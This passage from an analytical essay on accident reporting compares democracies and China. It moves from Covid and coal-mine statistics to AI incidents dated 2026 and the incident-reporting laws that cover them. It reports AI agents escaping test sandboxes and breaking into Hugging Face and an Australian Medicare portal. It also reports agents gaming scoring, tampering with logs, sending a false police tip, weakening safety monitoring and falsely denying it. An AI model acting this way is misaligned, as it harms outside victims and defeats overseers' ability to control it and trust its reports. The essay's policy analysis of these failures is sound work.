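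Democracies undercounted Covid deaths too. Researchers wrote in Fortune (2023) that some coroners in the United States openly said they left Covid off death records when it contradicted their political beliefs or when families asked them to. The researchers found more excess deaths than official Covid deaths in the vast majority of American counties. The World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million excess deaths in India, against an official count of 481,080, and India's objections delayed publication for months (Oman Observer's *Covid death toll far exceeds reported by countries*). India holds competitive elections, but V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy, so researchers who use different indexes will attribute the same undercount to different types of regime.

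The apparent authoritarian advantage disappears with better data. Aizenman, Cukierman and colleagues (2022), in *Gaps Between Official and Excess COVID-19 Mortality Measures*, divided countries into four groups from best to worst, and three-fifths of them changed groups when excess deaths replaced official ones. It is less clear that democracies had an advantage. The studies agree much more about which governments reported deaths honestly than about which ones saved lives.

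China is an exception to the average. Its lockdowns kept infections extremely low until late 2022. It dropped most restrictions that December, after the period these studies cover. Researchers at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle estimated that 1.87 million people died in the next two months, while officials reported about 83,000 deaths in hospitals. On these figures China hid most of its deaths, but the estimated toll is still about 130 deaths per 100,000 people, less than half the official American rate.

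New Zealand, a democracy, did better than either, with few or no excess deaths in the first years of the pandemic. It is also an island country that could easily close its borders. *Democracy’s crisis advantage seems conditional* analyzes islands separately for reasons like this.

### Separating democracy from wealth and state capacity

Studies usually separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth by comparing democracies and autocracies with similar incomes. This works poorly when there are few such pairs. Most rich autocracies are oil states or small trading centers such as Singapore, which makes them poor proxies for China. Also, if democracy helps a country become rich or build an honest civil service, a study that adjusts for wealth and honesty will leave out part of democracy's benefit.

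Knutsen and Kolvani addressed the hardest part of the problem, state capacity, by asking experts how impartially and lawfully each country's officials do their jobs. Moving from the worst to the best score was associated with about 320 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people, a much larger difference than any they found for democracy alone.

They also found that democracy and state capacity worked best together. Democracy was associated with fewer excess deaths only where state capacity was at least about as high as in Mexico or Poland. Where capacity was lowest, democracy may have been associated with more deaths. State capacity had no clear benefit in the least democratic countries. This makes sense if protection needs both officials who can act and people who can tell them what is going wrong. The two measures may overlap, because impartial, law-abiding officials are close to what many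 people mean by the rule of law, which V-Dem counts as part of liberal democracy. However, a different index of state capacity gave similar results.

*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) found no clear link between electoral democracy and either infections or the death rate among infected people. The study estimated both outcomes for 177 countries up to September 2021, adjusted for factors such as age, altitude and income, and then tested 28 other factors one at a time. Government effectiveness also had no clear link with either outcome, but higher trust was linked with fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 40% of the world's infections. Doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

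These results don't necessarily contradict Knutsen and Kolvani's, because a study that tests democracy alone could easily miss a benefit that appears only in capable states. The trust figures also need caution, because trusting countries may differ in other ways that slowed the virus, and people who live under a dictator may not tell a survey interviewer what they think of the government. About 60% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

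Bollyky and colleagues also found that pandemic preparedness scores did not predict how countries fared. The United States had ranked first on one of these indexes in 2019. The World Internet Conference's ratings of countries' preparedness for AI accidents measure much the same kind of thing, and nobody has tested them in an emergency.

### Coal mines and death ceilings

Comparisons within China avoid many of these difficulties because the ruling party stays the same while local rules and officials vary. They also cover the kind of accident a strong central state should be able to prevent.

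In 2001 China's top safety official admitted that the death rate in the country's coal mines was 11 times Russia's and 15 times India's. India was poorer and a democracy, but most of its coal came from open pits, which are safer than the deep mines China relied on. Officially recorded deaths in Chinese coal mines then fell from 6,995 in 2002 to 333 in 2018, although output more than doubled.

Chinese officials may have hidden some coal mining deaths, but probably not enough to explain the fall. Even if they reported every death in 2002 and only half of those in 2018, deaths would still have fallen by 90%. The United States took more than 50 years to cut deaths by 90% from its 1907 peak of 3,242. But China could buy modern equipment and copy other countries' rules, and in 2018 its mines still had about five times as many deaths per ton of coal as American mines.

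Growing wealth must explain some of the improvement in China's mine safety, but so must pressure from Beijing, which closed many small mines, tightened the rules and raised the penalties. *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017) compares periods when the central government handed control of mines to local authorities with periods when it took control back. Death rates were higher under local control, which Jia and Nie blame on collusion, in which local regulators protect companies instead of miners. This is good evidence that a central authority can overrule people who profit from unsafe conditions.

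Beijing also made local officials compete. Shi and Xi, in *Race to Safety*, studied quarterly deaths in 163 coal-mining cities from 2001 to 2011. When deaths fell in one city, they tended to fall in others in the same province, regardless of distance. The pattern did not hold across provincial borders, even between nearby cities. Provincial leaders rank their own cities' officials against one another, so an official whose rivals improve has to improve too. A 2017 summary by Peking University's National School of Development suggests that this competition may be one reason the mines became safer. But the same pattern could appear if officials were competing to hide deaths, and officials can also do less about safety when their rivals do less.

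A program that began in 2004 shows both effects. Each province received "death ceilings", yearly limits on different kinds of accidental death, and exceeding them hurt officials' chances of promotion. If officials reported deaths honestly, about as many reported totals should have landed just above a ceiling as just below it. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that the number of reports dropped sharply just above the ceiling.

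Fisman and Wang took the break as a sign of manipulation, and it is hard to believe that officials could control accidents so precisely. Some of the bunching could still be real, since a governor who has nearly reached the limit in November might close the most dangerous mines until January, which would save lives. Fisman and Wang also found that accidental deaths fell more in provinces that tied promotion to safety, so the targets seem to have both saved lives and corrupted the figures.

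Targets may also have weakened favoritism. In an earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, Fisman and Wang compared Chinese companies that had a former senior official among their top executives with companies that didn't. From 2008 to 2013, the connected companies had 0.084 workplace deaths a year per 1,000 employees, against 0.024 in the others, according to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*. The pattern also held when Fisman and Wang followed the same companies over time, which suggests it doesn't arise only because dangerous companies are more likely to hire officials.

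In years without a death, inspectors reported fewer major violations at connected companies than at others. The difference disappeared in years with a fatal accident, so inspectors apparently overlooked violations at connected companies until someone died. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting targets. Such targets can tempt officials to hide deaths, but they can also give inspectors a reason to enforce the rules against powerful companies.

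Pressure to meet targets also distorts statistics in democracies. After New York's police commanders came under pressure to cut crime, some officers recorded serious crimes as minor ones. In 2009, fellow officers took Adrian Schoolcraft, who had secretly taped his superiors, to a psychiatric ward, where he was held for six days. But a newspaper published his tapes the next year, and he later won a settlement from the city. An inspector in China with similar tapes would have had trouble getting them published.

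### How much of this applies to AI

For AI, these studies are most useful as a warning against taking incident counts at face value, especially since few reports of AI accidents come out of China. Reporting bias also affects companies, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more faults than a careless one and may look more dangerous if it publishes them. If a ministry promoted officials for keeping AI incidents below a ceiling, safety would probably improve somewhat, but some incidents would also go unreported, as happened with China's mines.

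Researchers uncovered the false figures on Covid and growth by comparing them with other evidence. Such checks are only partly available for AI.

| Subject | Figures from those in charge | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | Official Covid deaths | Excess deaths |
| Economic growth | Official growth rates | Light at night |
| Accidental deaths in China | Provincial reports | Bunching just below the ceiling |
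| Faults in a released AI model | The developer's reports | Tests by outsiders |
| Accidents inside an AI company | Internal records | Little or nothing without access to the company |

Open-weight models are the easiest to check because anyone can test them. A Chinese company that publishes a model cannot easily hide how that model behaves, even if its government wants it to. But tests of a published model will not show whether an earlier version escaped from the company's computers during training.

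We can learn much less about AI from the averages themselves. Neumayer and Plümper had 93 countries in their main sample, while nearly all frontier AI comes from two, which is too few for any statistical method to isolate the effect of democracy. Anyone using the worldwide averages for Covid deaths would have wrongly predicted that the United States would lose fewer people than China. By September 2021 the United States had recorded more than 200 Covid deaths per 100,000 people, well above the democratic average of 116, while China had recorded almost none and probably did have very few.

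Serious accidents with frontier AI are also rarer than the accidents in these studies, and their causes may be new. Thousands of Chinese miners died each year, mostly from well-understood causes such as gas explosions and collapsing roofs, so officials could see within months whether a new rule was working. By contrast, a country with a 2% annual risk of an AI catastrophe would have about an 82% chance of avoiding one for ten years, so a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that its government had the danger under control.

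## How democracies have handled AI accidents so far

In the summer of 2026, AI agents built by American companies broke into other organizations' computers without anyone telling them to. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and the damage was small, so these were near misses rather than serious accidents. But they are the best available test of whether democracies find, disclose and correct failures of frontier AI, because outsiders can now trace most of them from the event to its consequences. All dates in the table are in 2026.

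| Incident | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | June 19 | By August 12 | About September 24, from Australia's prime minister | A government taskforce and plans for an AI safety law in 2027 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | July 7–13 | Reportedly after a week | July 16, from Hugging Face; July 21, from OpenAI | An outside investigation and a lawsuit by California |
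| Anthropic models attacked outside systems during tests | Before July 30 | By July 30 | July 30, from Anthropic | A new system for blocking such attempts |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July | About two months later | October | No live internet access in Anthropic's internal tests |
| OpenAI's list of 19 misbehavior cases | Mostly May and June | At various times | In stages, by October 16 | No separate penalty known |
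| OpenAI agents weakened the company's safety monitoring | Shortly before October 20 | By October 20 | October, from OpenAI | Cited in California's lawsuit |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran the tests in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be isolated from other systems. The models escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

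Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had shared information on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents worked for days on ways to trick the scoring system and tried to tamper with logs.

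According to OpenAI's account, summarized in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, OpenAI's security team discovered the unusual activity, Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own servers, and the two companies then got in touch. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice for a week. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have found the problem itself, but late. OpenAI could apparently have shut the agents down at any time, so it failed more at detection than at control.

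Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI system had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI said that the agents were its own. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at the end of July. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier statement and promised more in the coming weeks, according to Fortune (2026). It published a full technical report on August 26, though Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had still not disclosed some things.

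Even so, the public had a fairly detailed explanation about six weeks after the attack ended, which is slower than for the Boeing 737 MAX but much faster than for Three Mile Island. Hugging Face did not need permission from OpenAI or a ministry to publish, and once it did, OpenAI could hardly stay silent. This supports Rice's argument, although a victim did what she expects Congress and reporters to do, and a victim with weaker security might not have noticed the attack.

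OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the safeguards it uses in its public products would have detected the attack, but it had not applied them to the test. The 2018 Uber crash had a similar cause, since engineers had switched off a brake that would have worked. OpenAI had a better excuse, because finding out the worst a model can do requires testing it without some of its usual restraints. But such a test also requires a sandbox that contains the model and someone to monitor it. OpenAI promised tighter network controls, regular security tests, closer monitoring of its models' written reasoning, changes to their training, and a central team to handle incidents.

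### Investigators by invitation

OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate the attack, but the investigation was small. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had first planned on two days, then invited them back twice. They looked mostly at the week OpenAI defined as the incident, although some of the activity began earlier.

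The investigators could not query the internal model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. The transcripts were also far too numerous for three people to read, so the investigators relied largely on GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the attack. In at least one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's behavior had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no sign that this was deliberate, but an inquiry into a more dangerous model could not safely assume that such failures would be unintentional.

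METR said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. That is reassuring, but OpenAI could have refused to admit the investigators at all. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island could compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over documents. The National Transportation Safety Board has similar powers and published its findings on the Uber crash, but no American body with such powers has yet published findings on an accident involving a frontier AI model.

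METR has called on AI companies to log misbehavior systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. It had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

### Ninety-seven days in Australia

On June 19, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

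Documents released by the Australian government make it possible to say where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the main dates:

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident; it found it in a review of billions of old agent runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia |
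| September 10 to about September 24 | 14 | The Australian government knew but had not told the public |

More than half of the delay came from slow detection. Better monitoring of the agent could have shortened it by almost eight weeks, while a law requiring OpenAI to report within 15 days of discovery would have shortened it by only two.

The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it only nine days after it arrived. Staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

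The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, finally described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Albanese told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems might have been affected. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) describe similar criticism.

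Australians learned about their government's delays because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the records. The minister responsible tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on November 23, two months after the breach became public. China has never published comparable records from the first weeks of the Wuhan outbreak.

The case also bears on the worry that a democracy protects its own voters better than foreigners. OpenAI waited four weeks to tell Australia about an attack on the Australian government. But that government answers to Australian voters and can set conditions for selling AI there. A poorer country that is a less valuable market for OpenAI would have less influence.

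### Anthropic's misdirected tests

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet.

Unlike in the attack on Hugging Face, the models in these cases had not escaped from anything. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had reason to think the real targets they attacked were simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Anthropic notified the affected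 organizations.

Anthropic also built a system that watches for models that try to get out of a test or unexpectedly have internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic made this correction without waiting for a court or a regulator.

On October 9, however, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported a broader problem. During tests and everyday internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

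The police site marked the tip as spam, so it apparently did no harm. If a detective had believed it, an innocent person might have become a suspect. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

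### What the companies publish and what they keep back

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began publishing a list of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The list had 19 cases by October 16, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Few companies in any industry publish a running list of their near misses. Other developers can use OpenAI's list to look for the same faults.

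The list may still be far from complete. California's lawyers allege that OpenAI officials told them the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If both figures count the same kind of incident, the public list covers less than a quarter of them. But the higher figure may include trivial cases that OpenAI could reasonably leave off the list, such as an agent that briefly opened a file it should not have. Only OpenAI can check, and California complains that the company will not let the state do so.

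Anthropic also withholds some evidence. In July it judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low, and METR published a review of that judgment on October 20. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

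Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There can be good reasons to withhold such examples, since a detailed account of how a model avoided monitoring might help people who want to misuse the model. But a company also benefits from withholding evidence that embarrasses it.

Openness worked in a limited way here. Anthropic let a critic read the private evidence, and the critic was free to say publicly that the private evidence was worse than what had been published. Readers now know that the published report made the evidence look better than it was, but not by how much.

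### California goes to court

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16.

Bonta argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. He alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, and that it ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their sandboxes. If he can prove this, the attack was, like Chernobyl and the 737 MAX crashes, an accident that insiders had enough information to prevent. He also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards.

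Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports his complaint that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with his office, and that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI company has found. METR's finding of incidents across the industry supports the claim that the problem is widespread, but it does not excuse OpenAI. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

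Bonta is suing under general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 for each violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 alleged incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI organizations named in the suit would each owe $200,000, which would hardly affect the company. The total could be much larger if the judge counted every customer misled by a false promise. Even so, the court order and any internal documents OpenAI had to produce would probably matter more than the fine.

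The lawsuit could also make companies less open. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring, so company lawyers may well advise publishing less next time. American aviation partly solves this problem. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting near misses since 1976, and regulators usually waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. AI companies have no equivalent, so one that keeps quiet about its near misses may avoid trouble that a more candid rival would face.

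Other lawsuits concern people whom AI may have harmed. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June, and several other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT contributed to delusions, suicides or violent crimes.

### What the law makes companies report

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws that require AI developers to report some incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
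|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property |
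| To whom | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | Without undue delay; an accompanying code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
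| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion in penalties under the EU's law, 1,500 times the maximum for one violation in California.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, failed its first big test. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is probably because the law counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but not if the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Hundreds of agents could therefore attack another company for a week without the developer having to report it.

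Democratic politics helped create this gap. In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress opposed a broader bill, SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators then weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

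The attack changed at least one company's position on SB 53. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*; Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking responsible while the state was examining its conduct, and a stricter law would also bind competitors that had not suffered the same embarrassment. Still, publicity about an accident had turned an opponent of the law into a supporter within five weeks, much as Rice's theory predicts.

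*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One possible gap is that the Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market, while the most dangerous accidents might involve a model that its developer uses only internally, perhaps to help build the next one.

Under these laws, officials also learn more than the public does. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymous yearly summaries. That may encourage companies to be frank, but journalists will learn little directly from the reports. A report to California also may not reach a victim abroad. If SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have reported it to California on time without telling the Australian government.

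*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to collect evidence before legislators write stricter rules. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check them. The study concludes that California still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. Few people can do this checking. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

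Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favors free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Still only bills in Congress

No US federal law requires AI developers to report accidents. As of December 4, members of Congress had made three major proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

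- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended.

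The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address accidents like those of 2026. Its evaluators could examine internal tests without being invited, and Hugging Face would have a clearer claim for damages. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

Rice's other safeguard, the congressional hearing, has partly worked. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or simply instruct the models to behave. The testimony identified an industry-wide weakness, but Congress has not yet acted on it. The federal government's testing framework is voluntary and secret.

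### How much credit openness deserves

On a favorable reading, the democratic system worked in 2026. People outside the United States now know how many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face and what day OpenAI emailed the Australian government. They know this because a victim, a senator, a state official and a small nonprofit could each demand or publish information without the others' permission. A government that controlled all four could have kept nearly everything secret.

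On a less favorable reading, the companies were in charge throughout. No American regulator discovered any of the incidents in the table. Apart from the attack on Hugging Face, the companies found them in their own records, often months late, and decided how much to reveal. They could have revealed much less without clearly breaking any American law on AI accidents.

Disclosure in the American system is voluntary, but companies face outside pressure to disclose. OpenAI published more after Hugging Face had gone public, reporters had found sources and an elected prosecutor had begun asking questions. Companies that expect an accident to be exposed have a reason to disclose it first. This pressure is much weaker when an accident happens entirely on the company's own computers and leaves no traces on anyone else's. On July 19, for example, five OpenAI agents ran commands on the company's own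 research computers and retrieved private grading code. OpenAI disclosed this itself, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), and the public could probably have learned of it otherwise only through a leak.

There is also good evidence that the companies learned from publicity. OpenAI searched billions of old runs and found the Medicare breach. Anthropic checked its own tests and reported what it found. The US Army made no such check in 2014, when it kept shipping live anthrax after another government laboratory had admitted a similar mistake. Amodei also cited the attack on Hugging Face as one reason he wanted to slow AI development.

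It is less clear whether the companies have fixed the underlying fault. The Medicare breach, the police tip and most of the cases on OpenAI's list happened between May and July, before the companies had announced their main reforms. They came to light only in September and October, so the order of disclosure is a misleading guide to whether the same failure has kept happening. These cases show how common the problem was before the reforms, but they provide little evidence of whether the reforms worked.

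The monitoring cases OpenAI described in October are more worrying because they were recent. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. Two months earlier, OpenAI had made better monitoring central to its plan to prevent another attack. OpenAI said the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. It disclosed the failure quickly and, as far as anyone can tell, honestly. But even with full disclosure, OpenAI cannot be confident of correcting a fault it does not yet understand.

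## How China prevents and reports AI accidents

China requires AI companies to test their models before release and report accidents afterwards. The United States has no national rule requiring either, and China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than California's. But Chinese officials mostly check the content of a model's answers, and companies report accidents to the government, which doesn't have to tell the public.

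### Permission to launch

A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public goes through four steps:

1. It tests the model, or hires someone to test it, with a long list of questions.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, with details of its training data and filters.
3. Provincial officials try out the model and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing.
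4. If the CAC approves, it adds the service to a public list and the company can launch.

A technical standard from February 2024 set out what a company's own tests should cover. It listed 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, breaches of business secrecy and invasions of privacy. The company had to prepare at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Only two risks concerned inaccurate or unhelpful answers, and they applied to sensitive uses such as medical advice and automated control. None of the 31 concerned a model that breaks out of a test or hides what it is doing.

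Chinese regulators already focused on content before chatbots became popular. Sheehan notes that China's first AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, also required safety evaluations, mainly to stop politically sensitive posts and violations of citizens' rights. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a company can pass an *anquan* assessment even if nobody has checked for the failures that worry AI safety researchers.

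Registration is still useful because officials know who runs each public service, can refuse a launch, and could add questions about dangerous behavior without a new law. But they see a model only when a company wants to offer it to the public. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and a Chinese company running the same test on an unreleased model would not yet have had to register it.

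China's rules for AI companions, chatbots that imitate a friend or partner, address user safety as well as forbidden speech. The University of Cologne's *Regulation of AI* describes a compulsory assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and once a service has a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. Companies must also send a reminder to anyone who chats for more than two hours without a break. The final version of the rules bans virtual partners for minors, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, published in AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI. These rules address accidents like the delusions and suicides alleged in American lawsuits over ChatGPT.

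In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The agencies named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at noticing, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Developers may hire outsiders to assess their systems, but China, unlike Amodei, has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

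Officials are also working on better tests through a state-led project to measure problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact (Chen, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, July 2026). But enforcement still mostly follows the older priorities. In October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributed the year's tougher enforcement to requirements to label AI-made content and to new rules for particular industries.

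### Four hours to tell the government

Since November 1, 2025, companies that run networks in China have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The table is based on the law firm Mayer Brown's guide, *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), and China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*.

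| Where the incident happens | First report | Who receives it | When the national regulator must hear of the worst cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as a power grid | Within 1 hour | The department that supervises the operator, and the police | Within another 30 minutes |
| A central government body | Within 2 hours | Its own cyberspace office | Within another hour |
| Any other network operator, including a typical AI company | Within 4 hours | The provincial office of the CAC | Within another hour |

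Beijing should therefore hear about the worst accidents at an AI company within five hours of the company noticing them, while the EU and California usually give companies days to report.

The first report can be short, covering what happened, how bad it is and what the company is doing about it. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, the company must also explain the root causes, who was responsible and what it has changed. A company that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly may escape punishment, while one that hid the incident faces heavier penalties if serious harm results. The United States offers similar leniency to pilots who report safety incidents, but not to AI companies.

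The rules don't mention AI, but they define an incident broadly, as any event that damages networks, information systems or data and harms the country, society or the economy. DLA Piper's *China new stricter and 4-hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) confirms that software defects and failures can count. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records, the hospital would probably have to report it.

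A near miss may not have to be reported, because the duty to report depends on the damage. A company must report if it loses the personal information of more than a million people, for example, or if the direct loss exceeds 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The attack on Hugging Face did little damage, so a similar attack in China might fall below the reporting threshold, as the real one did in California. If a model deceived its testers without damaging anything, its developer would not have to report it under these rules.

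A short deadline also helps only after someone has noticed the problem. In the Australian Medicare case, more than half of the delay came before OpenAI noticed it.

The procedures do not require the company or the government to tell the public. China's privacy law requires companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, with some exceptions, but that would not cover an AI agent that escaped without accessing anyone's data. Members of the public can submit information through a hotline, a website or email, but they have no right to see what companies have reported.

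California keeps its incident reports out of public records too. The larger difference is that Hugging Face could publish its own account of the attack without asking anyone, while a Chinese company in its position would have to consider whether its regulator wanted the attack made public.

The provincial office is another weak point. Alibaba and DeepSeek are both based in Hangzhou. Provincial officials have good reason to be proud of these companies and might be tempted to hold back a report, as officials in Wuhan did with early Covid cases. The new procedures include penalties for agencies that fail to pass reports on, but these work only if someone in Beijing finds out.

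China has also prepared specifically for AI emergencies. Guidelines from September 2025 explain how to grade and handle AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI that creates no new duties for companies.

### How officials describe loss of control

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the clearest record of what Chinese officials fear. TC260, a committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, has published a new version every September since 2024 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

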